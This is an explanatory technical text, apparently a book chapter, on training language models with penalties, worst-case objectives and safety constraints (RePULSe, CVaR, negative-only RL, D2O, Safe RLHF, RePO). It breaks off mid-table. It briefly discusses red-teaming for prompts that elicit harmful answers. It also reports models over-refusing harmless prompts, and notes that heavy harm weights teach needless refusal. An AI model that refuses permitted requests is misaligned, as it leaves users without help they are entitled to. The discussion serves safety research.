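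These tests are too small to measure one-in-a-million failures. They also score answers with the same reward model that guided training. If that model gave the firecracker answer a 6, the target distribution would give the answer almost no probability, and training would not push the proposal model to sample it. On ordinary prompts, the proposal model tended to write nonsense, so some of its samples were failures that matter less than harmful advice.

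RePULSe takes roughly twice as much computation per policy update as ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues found that when the KL penalty was weaker and the policy took longer to converge, RePULSe fell far behind standard methods that had made twice as many updates. They expect it to catch up with enough training, but they lacked the computing power to check. They also doubt how well the proposal model would explore at a larger scale. An already well-behaved policy produces few bad answers, so the proposal model has little to learn from. A capable proposal model would also be dangerous if someone stole or released it, because its purpose is to write harmful text.

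*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find rare outputs without training a second model. The method samples from the original model and uses the model's internal state to judge which partly written answers seem likely to end in the failure, periodically shifting its effort towards them. Liu and colleagues used it to estimate how often failures occur, but the failures it finds could in principle also serve as training examples.

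### Making a known failure appear

A developer who knows what a failure looks like can induce it on purpose. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Qwen-Scope* for endless repetition in Alibaba's Qwen models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into many separate features, to find features whose activity rises sharply when the model gets stuck in a loop. They then amplified those features while the model wrote one answer in each group of training samples. This made that answer likely to repeat itself, and the usual comparison within the group penalised it.

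They tested this on models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, using about 10,000 new prompts. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced repetition only slightly. With one induced failure per group, repetition fell sharply early in training and kept falling to a very low level at all three sizes. The effects on other abilities were mixed. The largest model gained 5.8 percentage points on a multilingual maths test, compared with 1.1 from ordinary reinforcement learning, but it lost 0.7 points on instruction following, compared with a gain of 0.3 from ordinary reinforcement learning.

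The researchers first tried to induce unusually good answers. That failed because amplifying a feature doesn't produce correct reasoning and can make the text less fluent. Clumsy text matters less in a bad example, since the model is learning to avoid it.

The way a bad example is made can still affect the results of training. When every answer in a GRPO group gets the same score, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) compares three ways of adding failures to such groups. All three made the scores vary again, but having the model write an entire unsuccessful answer itself gave the best average results on eight benchmarks.

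*Qwen-Scope* also covers models that suddenly switch language. After training on demonstrations, a 1.7-billion-parameter model switched to Chinese in 0.81% of responses that should have contained none. Adding GRPO reduced this to 0.66%. Adding a term to the demonstration training that directly suppressed the Chinese-language features instead reduced it to 0.22%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the results were much closer, at 0.70% with GRPO and 0.66% with suppression. The researchers did not suppress the repetition features this way because those features are also active when a user asks for repetition.

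### Harsher scores for bad answers

It is simpler to keep sampling from the policy and change the scores. One reward transformation that Zhao and colleagues tested is

$$r'=r-a\,e^{-k r}$$

which barely changes high scores but makes low ones much lower. With $a=1$ and $k=0.5$, a helpful answer's score falls from 2 to 1.6 and a harmful one's from −3 to −7.5. The gap between them grows from 5 to 9.1, so with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.5$ the harmful answer's odds shrink by a factor of about $10^{-8}$ instead of $4.5\times10^{-5}$.

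A harsher score therefore lowers the minimum probability that the KL penalty allows for a bad answer, but it has no direct effect on an answer that the policy never produces. Zhao and colleagues show that if RePULSe used the policy itself as the proposal, it would on average be equivalent to a reward transformation of this kind. They included both versions in their larger tests, and RePULSe with a trained proposal did better where bad answers were rarest. This suggests that finding bad answers helped in a way that penalising them more heavily could not.

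### Training on the worst fraction

Another approach trains on the worst outcomes instead of the average. Its usual objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward of the worst fraction $f$ of responses:

$$\text{CVaR}_f=\mathbb{E}\big[r \mid r\le r_f\big]$$

where $r_f$ is the cut-off score for that fraction. Before training, the answers about the barking dog have an average score of 1.55, and the worst 10% of them average −0.9. If half of the harmful answers became helpful, the overall average would rise only to 1.63, but the average of the worst 10% would improve to −0.45.

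*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes CVaR as one of a family of measures that give each part of the distribution its own weight. Equal weights produce the ordinary average. A developer might put most of the weight on the worst answers for a medical assistant, and spread it more evenly for a general chatbot.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) train on every sample at first, then gradually discard the better ones until only the worst fraction of each batch remains. Starting with the worst fraction alone would give the model too few successful answers to learn from. They trained GPT-2 to finish film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity, and measured the results on the most negative or toxic prompts. On the film reviews, the average sentiment score for these prompts was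 −2.6 before training, −1.2 after ordinary RLHF and −0.4 after worst-fraction training. Fluency was slightly worse, with a perplexity of 47 compared with 44 for ordinary RLHF. The method also outperformed ordinary RLHF on both toxicity tasks, and in a single run with a 6-billion-parameter model.

This experiment concerns difficult prompts more than rare answers. Each batch mixed many prompts, so the lowest scores came largely from hostile prompts. A one-in-a-million answer to a friendly question would seldom have appeared in a batch.

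In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply CVaR separately to the answers to each prompt. They also train a single model with an adjustable setting for $f$. The table compares versions of a 70-million-parameter model on two tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% |
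|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.57 | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| On the worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| On the worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training, improved most film reviews, but the worst fifth scored lower than before training. Training on the worst 10% avoided this drop, but the other reviews scored somewhat lower than they did with the worst 90%. The review scores varied a lot between runs, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. On the harmlessness task, however, the model trained on the worst 10% did better on both measures.

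The worst 10% of samples is still far too large a fraction to isolate the firecracker answer, which appears once in 100,000 attempts. To concentrate on that answer, training would have to discard 99,999 of every 100,000 samples. Worst-fraction training makes better use of the bad answers that are sampled, but it doesn't increase how often they are sampled.

### Searching for prompts that expose failures

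In red-teaming, people (such as Anthropic's crowdworkers) or other language models search for prompts that lead a model to misbehave. Developers can then sample answers to those prompts and penalise the bad ones. If a failure occurs once in a million answers to ordinary prompts but once in 20 answers to a prompt found this way, 20 answers to that prompt will include, on average, one failure to penalise.

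RePULSe searches for bad answers to a given prompt, so it can be combined with red teaming. A red team can find a prompt that sometimes leads to harmful advice, then use a proposal model to look for less common kinds of harmful advice in response to the same prompt.

Penalising bad responses to red-team prompts helps with ordinary use only if the effect carries over to ordinary prompts. A model might learn to be cautious with suspicious-looking requests and still recommend firecrackers to a tired neighbour. Finding a failure also doesn't show how often users will encounter it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that searches for extreme failures show where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail on a chosen distribution of prompts.

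The red team also has to cover enough kinds of failure. *Qwen-Scope* reports an attempt to fill gaps in coverage by writing prompts for safety-related features that the existing data left inactive. The new prompts activated 99.74% of the target features. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate suitable answers, using 4,000 of the new examples and 4,000 existing ones. Its overall safety accuracy was 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for a model trained on 8,000 existing examples and 78.75% for one trained on 120,000.

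The model improved on the other 8,000-example model only because it refused fewer harmless prompts (20.5%, compared with 34.5%). Harmful prompts succeeded slightly more often (24%, compared with 22%).

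## When penalties alone are enough

A model trained on math problems only by penalising its wrong answers can improve about as much as one trained with standard reinforcement learning, which also rewards right answers. This is the strongest evidence that penalties can work well on their own. Penalties alone failed in other experiments, and the differences between the experiments suggest when they are enough.

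### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied training in which a program compares the model's final answer with the known solution. A correct response earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, so training needs no reward model. The quantity to maximise for each problem $x$ has two parts:

$$J=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y \mid x)\;-\sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}}\pi(y \mid x)$$

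Zhu and colleagues trained some models on the first part alone, so that only correct answers changed the model, and others on the second part alone, so that only incorrect answers did. They used 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems.

They measured the results with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and Pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all, given many attempts. The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on the MATH test problems and problems from two other competitions.

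| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 | AMC23, Pass@1 | AMC23, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
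| Penalties, with rewards at one-tenth strength | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training with penalties alone came within a point of PPO on MATH. It also preserved the model's ability to find a solution in 256 attempts, which training with rewards alone reduced. At 256 attempts, the penalty-only model tied with the untrained one on MATH and AMC23 and led by only two of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as better at every number of attempts.

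The second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with this "thinking" mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO. The untrained model scored 94.5% with thinking switched on, so the penalties mostly brought out an ability it already had. Rewards alone did not bring out this ability, and they lowered some scores.

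Rewards alone also quickly reduced the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. With penalties alone, entropy stayed close to its original level. Zhu and colleagues give several reasons why penalties did so little damage. A wrong solution contains many ordinary words and correct steps, but the softmax keeps the penalty small on any token to which the model gives a probability near 1. The probability taken from penalised tokens goes mainly to alternatives that the model already gave high probability. Training on a problem also stops changing the model once the model no longer gets that problem wrong.

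These safeguards did not last. After hundreds of updates, performance under penalties alone declined noticeably. Keeping the rewards at one-tenth strength prevented the decline.

### Why rewards and penalties can have the same effect

The two sums in the formula for $J$ add up to one, so raising the first is the same goal as lowering the second. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, use the corresponding identity for training updates. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are correct and $q=1-p$ the share that are incorrect. Let $g_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over correct answers, and $g_-$ its average over incorrect ones. Then

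$$p\,g_+=-q\,g_-$$

The average update from rewarding correct answers equals the average update from penalising incorrect ones, so with unlimited samples from the current policy, a single step would be the same either way.

In the four-answer example about the barking dog, penalising one recorded sedative answer raised the logit of its paraphrase. The outcome changes if training instead samples new answers and penalises whichever harmful one appears. With a step size of 1, the average update lowers the logits of the sedative answer and its paraphrase by 0.10 and 0.06, and raises those of the refusal and the advice to talk to the neighbour by 0.12 and 0.04. Rewarding the two acceptable answers whenever they appeared would produce exactly the same average changes.

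With a limited number of samples, however, some updates are noisier than others. The next table shows the average squared size of the update from one answer, assuming correct and incorrect answers move the parameters by about the same amount. The useful part of the update is the same across each row, so a larger number means more noise.

| Share of answers that are correct | Rewards only | Penalties only | Both, relative to the average reward |
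|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 63% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Penalties alone give a less noisy signal than rewards alone when the model is right more than half the time. When it is right 90% of the time, penalties alone are almost as good as penalties and rewards together, but when it is right 10% of the time, they need roughly nine times as many samples as rewards alone to give an equally clear signal.

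### Experiments in which penalties alone did badly

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) reduced training to its simplest form in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They trained on one mathematics problem, sampled one answer per round and used its reward without subtracting a baseline. This setup resembles a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs.

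Training on a single problem worked well when the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In one case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters went from solving the problem about 10% of the time to solving it every time, in around 200 rounds. Its accuracy on the whole MATH test rose from about 2% to 40%. Hu and colleagues then changed the rewards to 0 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Both the Llama model and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters kept getting the training problem wrong, and their test scores mostly fell.

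Zhu and colleagues' penalty-only runs used the same two values and the same learning rate, but they averaged over thousands of answers from a model that already solved most MATH problems. Hu and colleagues used one answer at a time, from much weaker models. When a model is nearly always wrong, $p$ is tiny, so the average update is close to zero, while the noise is greatest. A wrong answer contributes no update from the reward under the 0-and-1 scheme, but under the other scheme every wrong answer moves the parameters, and a model that has stopped finding the solution gets almost no guidance for finding it again.

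*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a weaker version of Zhu and colleagues' result. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, penalties alone only matched the Pass@32 of DAPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and the paper concludes that penalties alone help only certain models. Training with only rewards or only penalties damaged reasoning, and the damage grew as training continued, but penalties alone did better than rewards alone on validation problems.

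Open-ended questions are harder because no program can check whether an answer is right. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on Chinese medical questions. They sampled four answers to each question and scored each answer on its format, its similarity to a reference answer and a language model's rating of its reasoning. They treated an answer as negative if it scored below the average of the four. In the table, word overlap measures similarity to the reference, and the judge is another language model.

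| Training | Urology, word overlap | Urology, judge | General medicine, word overlap | General medicine, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and penalties (GRPO) | 0.312 | 0.744 | 0.186 | 0.649 |
| Rewards only | 0.293 | 0.738 | 0.147 | 0.783 |
| Penalties only | 0.327 | 0.702 | 0.194 | 0.544 |

Penalties alone produced the most overlap with the reference answers but the lowest ratings from the judge. The model's entropy also rose sharply during training. One likely reason for the poor ratings is that a below-average answer may still be good, so penalising it gives the model little information about how to answer well.

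Decugis and colleagues offer an explanation for the rising entropy. Every penalty slightly raises the logits of tokens the model did not choose, and every reward slightly lowers them. These side effects cancel when rewards and penalties balance, but accumulate when penalties dominate. Improbable tokens get only a tiny push, but Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales the steps so that these tokens rise about as fast as plausible ones. Training then gradually makes text that makes no sense in context more likely. The same process could explain the decline in Zhu and colleagues' long runs, although they did not test this.

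The main studies differ in so many ways that their results do not contradict one another.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 7,500 maths problems | one maths problem | open-ended medical questions |
| Model size | 4 and 7 billion | 1 and 1.5 billion | 8 billion |
| Answers penalised | incorrect | incorrect | below the group's average |
| Answers per round | 8,192 | 1 | 4 per question |
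| Baseline | none | none | group average |
| KL penalty | none | weak | weak |
| Penalties alone | close to PPO and GRPO | failed | more overlap, lower ratings |

This comparison can't show which difference matters most. To find out, someone would have to repeat Zhu and colleagues' experiment while changing one setting at a time, starting with the number of answers per round and the model's initial accuracy.

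### How strongly to weight mistakes

Most of these researchers ended up recommending a mixture of penalties and rewards. Zhu and colleagues made penalties ten times as strong as rewards. Zeng and colleagues found in two separate searches that penalties five times as strong as rewards worked best on the urology questions. On the general medical questions, that ratio had no clear advantage, and the highest word overlap came from using penalties alone or making them 20 times as strong as rewards.

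Decugis and colleagues compared different weightings of rewards and penalties on programming and mathematics, using models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. They advise starting with rewards and penalties in balance, and strengthening the penalties only if entropy collapses. Their 7-billion-parameter runs used penalties two to three times as strong as rewards, but in their 32-billion-parameter run penalties were only 1.25 times as strong. They suggest that a smaller model's correct solutions follow a few fragile patterns, so rewarding them makes the model repeat itself sooner.

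They also found that output tended to be less varied when entropy was higher, so entropy alone can't explain why penalties preserved Pass@256 in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

Both groups propose adjusting the balance between rewards and penalties during training. Zeng and colleagues multiply the weight on rewards by the ratio of current to initial entropy, so rewards get stronger when the model's choices become too scattered. On the urology questions, this scored an average of 0.664, against 0.662 for penalties alone, excluding the judge's ratings. Decugis and colleagues strengthen penalties when entropy falls below a target, and shift attention between easy and hard problems. Their method beat the best fixed weightings on a programming test at every value of $k$ they report.

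### Mistakes that look right

Some incorrect solutions may be more useful for training than others. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write convincing but incorrect solutions. It earned the highest reward when its final answer was wrong, its format was correct, and both a reward model and a language model judge rated its reasoning as sound. They then used DPO to train other models to prefer their own correct solutions to the plausible incorrect ones.

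They applied this to three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Using the plausible errors raised the models' average scores over seven tests by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points, while using the models' ordinary mistakes lowered them by 0.7, 4.4 and 0.6 points. The paper's headline gain of 2.03% matches a comparison with a different model, which had learned to imitate flawed reasoning after reinforcement learning.

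Plausible errors were therefore better than ordinary ones, although they added little to reinforcement learning. Every pair contained a correct solution, so the experiment does not show that plausible errors would work without one. Plausible errors also carry a risk, because likelihood displacement in the experiments on refusals was worst for pairs whose two responses the network represented similarly.

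### Training on rejected text

For harmful answers, people may be able to supply reliable examples of what to avoid even when their examples of good answers are poor. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, found that the preferred answers in a public safety dataset were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and that some were toxic. They discarded the preferred answers and used the model's own responses in their place. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O), minimises

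$$L_{\text{D2O}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\rho_\theta(y_i)-\alpha\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\Big)$$

Here $y_l$ is the answer that people rejected, $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are the model's own responses, and $\rho_\theta$ is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, as in DPO. The loss falls when the rejected answer becomes less likely relative to the model's own responses. Averaging over 11 of those responses limits the damage if one of them is harmful.

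Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on rejected answers to about 14,000 prompts. Separate reward models scored the results, and GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Plain penalty on rejected answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
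| Fading penalty on rejected answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| DPO on human comparisons | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| D2O without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |

Ties were common, so a win rate below 50% does not mean a model usually lost. D2O reduced harmfulness far more than the other methods in the table, though it also made the model somewhat less helpful. Its success depended on the model's own responses, which showed the model what to write even though people supplied only negative examples. Duan and colleagues obtained many of these responses by adding moral instructions to the prompt, and most of the benefit disappeared without those instructions.

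The fading penalty in the table is what remains of D2O without the model's own responses:

$$L=\log\big(1+\rho_\theta(y_l)^{\beta}\big)$$

Like the unlikelihood loss, it weakens as the rejected answer becomes less likely, because its strength is proportional to $\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty has two-thirds of its initial strength once the answer is a thousand times less likely, and less than a fifth once it is ten billion times less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method for making a model forget selected text, uses a loss of this form.

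Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs, so a developer could use a complaint about the sedative answer without finding a better answer to the same prompt. KTO normally uses both kinds of label, so its success doesn't show that penalties alone are enough. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) describes a method that can use either kind by itself, and reports stable learning from only negative labels.

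### The argument that prohibitions are finite

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) offers a general explanation for these successes. When people choose the better of two answers, they weigh accuracy, tone, detail and many other qualities, and the importance of each depends on the others and on who is asking. No finite set of comparisons can capture all this, so models learn shortcuts, such as agreeing with the user. Cheng argues that errors are simpler, because someone can check whether an answer contradicts itself without knowing the ideal answer.

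Cheng concludes that developers could in principle list all the prohibitions. Each new one would rule out more responses without readmitting any, until almost everything left was acceptable. Cheng draws on Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. Cheng offers no new experiments but cites Zhu and colleagues' results, D2O, NPO and KTO in support.

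The mathematics results fit this argument less well than they seem to. A typical MATH problem has one correct final answer and countless wrong ones, so a list of errors would be far longer than a list of right answers. Penalties worked because a program could recognise any wrong answer.

The same distinction matters for harmful text. "Do not advise anyone to hurt an animal" is a single rule, but countless responses break it, some of them using euphemisms. The rule excludes them all only if the person or program applying it recognises them all. Adding a written rule never permits a response that was already forbidden, but penalising one response in training can make another forbidden response more common, as happened with the paraphrase of the sedative answer.

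Recognising a violation often also depends on context. "Give the dog one tablet an hour before the fireworks" is ordinary advice from a vet to the dog's owner, but dangerous advice to an angry neighbour. To tell these apart, a judge has to know who is asking and why, which is what Cheng says makes preferences difficult to specify.

Even a simple, checkable prohibition can fail when the prohibited response is likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used 2,500 prompts to test instructions not to use a particular word. Models used the word anyway in 5% of samples when its probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%. These instructions were given in the prompt, and training might work better.

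Cheng also predicts that more capable models will give shorter answers, because they have learned more about what to leave out. Zeng and colleagues found that penalties alone made answers longer, and *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports the same result. Neither study compared models of different ability, so the results don't refute Cheng's prediction, but they are evidence against the mechanism Cheng proposes.

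Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and proposes using prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. This more modest proposal is reasonable where a violation is easy to recognise in any context, such as an invented citation. It also depends on the model already being likely to write good answers, because gibberish breaks no safety rule.

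### Conditions that favour penalties

Penalties are most likely to work alone when good answers are already probable. Probability taken from a bad answer then tends to move to good ones, and the updates are less noisy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B met this condition, since it solved 63% of the MATH test problems on its first attempt before this training. Penalties alone are less likely to be enough for a weak model on a difficult problem, because good answers are improbable there.

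Checking also has to be reliable. Di and colleagues tried training without requiring the rejected answers to be incorrect, which meant that some could be correct solutions. The model's average on five mathematics tests fell from 33.3% before training to 27.0%. With the requirement in place, the average rose to 34.5%. Missing a bad answer is harmful too, because that answer escapes the penalty.

Finally, the samples should come from the current policy, because rewards and penalties are not interchangeable otherwise. Asymmetric REINFORCE, a method for training on older samples, lowers the baseline so that rewards count for more and penalties for less. The reason, according to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), is that a different policy's mistakes are not especially worth learning from. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the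 baseline is equivalent to also training the model to imitate an older version's responses. Older samples are common in large systems that generate answers and update the model at the same time. *ASymPO* (2026) finds that positive and negative updates can become unbalanced in such systems, which makes training unstable.

The barking dog prompt meets these conditions fairly well for common failures. The model already gives helpful answers 82% of the time, a grader can usually recognise advice to drug a dog, and new samples are easy to generate. Penalties alone might therefore remove most of the sedative answers. They would do much less to reduce the firecracker answers, which almost never appear in new samples.

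The mathematics tests would not reveal such a problem. Pass@256 counts a question as solved even if 255 of the 256 answers are wrong, whereas a safe assistant must not give even one seriously harmful answer in a very large number. After penalty-only training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still got about 24% of its MATH answers wrong, and Qwen3-4B got 6% wrong. Those are good results in mathematics, but a chatbot that gave harmful advice 6% of the time would be unfit for use.

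## Setting a limit on harm instead of subtracting points

Most of the methods so far give each response a single score. If that score combines helpfulness with harm, a harmful response can still score well by being very helpful. A developer can instead set a limit on harm and train the model to be as helpful as possible within it.

### How helpfulness buys back harm

Suppose a developer scores answers about the barking dog separately for helpfulness and harm, with harm scores below zero for safe answers. The answer that suggests hiding a sedative in meat gets 7 for helpfulness, because it would stop the noise tonight, and 3 for harm. The answer that suggests talking to the neighbour gets only 2 for helpfulness, because that takes longer, and −1 for harm. If the developer subtracts harm from helpfulness, the sedative answer scores 4 and the other scores 3, so training makes the sedative answer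 more common.

Counting harm double fixes this, because the sedative then scores 1 and talking to the neighbour scores 4. But too heavy a weight teaches the model to refuse questions it could have answered safely. Suppose a refusal gets −2 for helpfulness and −3 for harm. If harm counts five times, the refusal scores 13 and talking to the neighbour only 7. Only a weight between 1.25 and 2 gives talking to the neighbour the highest score. The right range differs from prompt to prompt, and nobody knows it in advance.

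With a limit, the developer doesn't have to choose a weight. If the developer accepts only answers with a harm score of 0 or less, the sedative answer is ruled out however helpful it is. Talking to the neighbour then ranks above the refusal because it is more helpful.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built a training method on this idea. It solves a constrained problem:

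$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\tau$$

Here the reward $r$ measures only helpfulness, the cost $c$ measures harm, and $\tau$ is the limit. Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a limit on the cost of every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limit the average cost over all prompts and responses. An average limit still allows some harmful responses. With a limit of 0 and only the two answers above, a model could recommend the sedative a quarter of the time, because three answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 3.

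The method needs separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Annotators checked each response against 14 kinds of harm, including cruelty to animals, and marked it as safe or unsafe. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

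The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm labels train a cost model, a second scorer that measures harm separately from helpfulness. If annotators ranked $y_a$ as more harmful than $y_b$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{cost}}=-\log\sigma\big(c(y_a)-c(y_b)\big)-\log\sigma\big(u_a\,c(y_a)\big)-\log\sigma\big(u_b\,c(y_b)\big)$$

where $u$ is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Comparisons alone leave a score without a natural zero, and a limit needs one. On test data, the three cost models that Dai and colleagues trained put between 85% and 96% of responses on the correct side of zero.

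### How the multiplier moves

To enforce the limit, training maximises $r-\lambda c$, where the weight $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Unlike a fixed weight, the multiplier changes during training according to how far the recent average cost $\bar c$ is from the limit:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar c-\tau)$$

The table shows three updates with the settings from the last round of the experiment, where $\alpha=0.04$, $\tau=-3$ and the multiplier starts at 1. The average costs are invented. The last two columns give $r-\lambda c$ for the two answers.

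| Average cost | Distance from limit | New multiplier | Sedative | Talk to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 5 above | 1.22 | 3.34 | 3.22 |
| 0 | 3 above | 1.41 | 2.76 | 3.41 |
| −5 | 2 below | 1.26 | 3.21 | 3.26 |

The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the limit. By the second update, the neighbour response has overtaken the sedative response. Once the average cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

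Harm still lowers a response's score without ruling the response out. At the final multiplier, a sedative answer that scored 8 for helpfulness would outscore the neighbour by almost a point. In theory, the best policy under a limit on average harm is usually also the best policy for some fixed weight on harm, so the updates mainly serve to find that weight.

The logarithm keeps the multiplier above zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the more common update, which moves $\lambda$ in proportion to the violation and sets it to zero if it would become negative. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, notes that these methods often satisfy their constraints weakly or oscillate. One reason is that the multiplier depends on costs the policy has already incurred, so it can keep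 rising after the policy has improved enough.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF in three rounds, starting with Alpaca. In each round, annotators labelled the current model's responses, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before updating the policy. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still provoked harmful answers and added them to the training data. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the others.

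Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Based on ratings from human comparisons, the final model would beat Alpaca about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

Fresh labels and harder prompts probably account for part of this improvement. To isolate the effect of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but made the other worse. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the responses. They didn't test weights between 1 and 2, one of which might have narrowed the gap.

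### What an average can hide

Peng, Guo and colleagues give an example with two prompts in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). The model's answer to the first has a harm score of −10, and its answer to the second has a score of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 on the average score even if it answers the second prompt harmfully every time. They call this "safety compensation".

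The next table extends the example to stricter limits, all set at 0. In the second row, nine out of ten answers to each prompt have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 5, so the average is −1.3.

| Model's behaviour | Overall average | Average for each prompt | Every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always harmful on one of two prompts | within limit | over limit | over limit |
| Harmful once in ten answers to each prompt | within limit | within limit | over limit |
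| Never harmful | within limit | within limit | within limit |

Peng and colleagues also found the problem in a real model. Its average harm score was already below the limit, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and further training with a limit on the average did not make it safer.

Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), stops safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. It maximises

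$$r(x,y)-\lambda\max\{c(x,y),0\}$$

so any cost below zero counts as zero. In the two-prompt example, the average of the costs counted this way is 2.5 instead of −2.5. Safe RLHF would lower its multiplier, whereas RePO raises its own. RePO's multiplier never falls, though Peng and colleagues cap it to keep it under control.

RePO also does not reward a response for being safer than necessary. In the barking dog example, the refusal scores −2 and the suggestion to talk to the neighbour scores 2 whatever the multiplier, so a heavy penalty on harm no longer favours refusing. With any multiplier above 1.67, the sedative response scores lower than the suggestion to talk to the neighbour.

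The table shows the percentage of safe answers from two models, according to a cost model and to GPT-4.

| Training | Alpaca, cost model | Alpaca, GPT-4 | Llama 3.2 (3B), cost model | Llama 3.2 (3B), GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0 | 23.7 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
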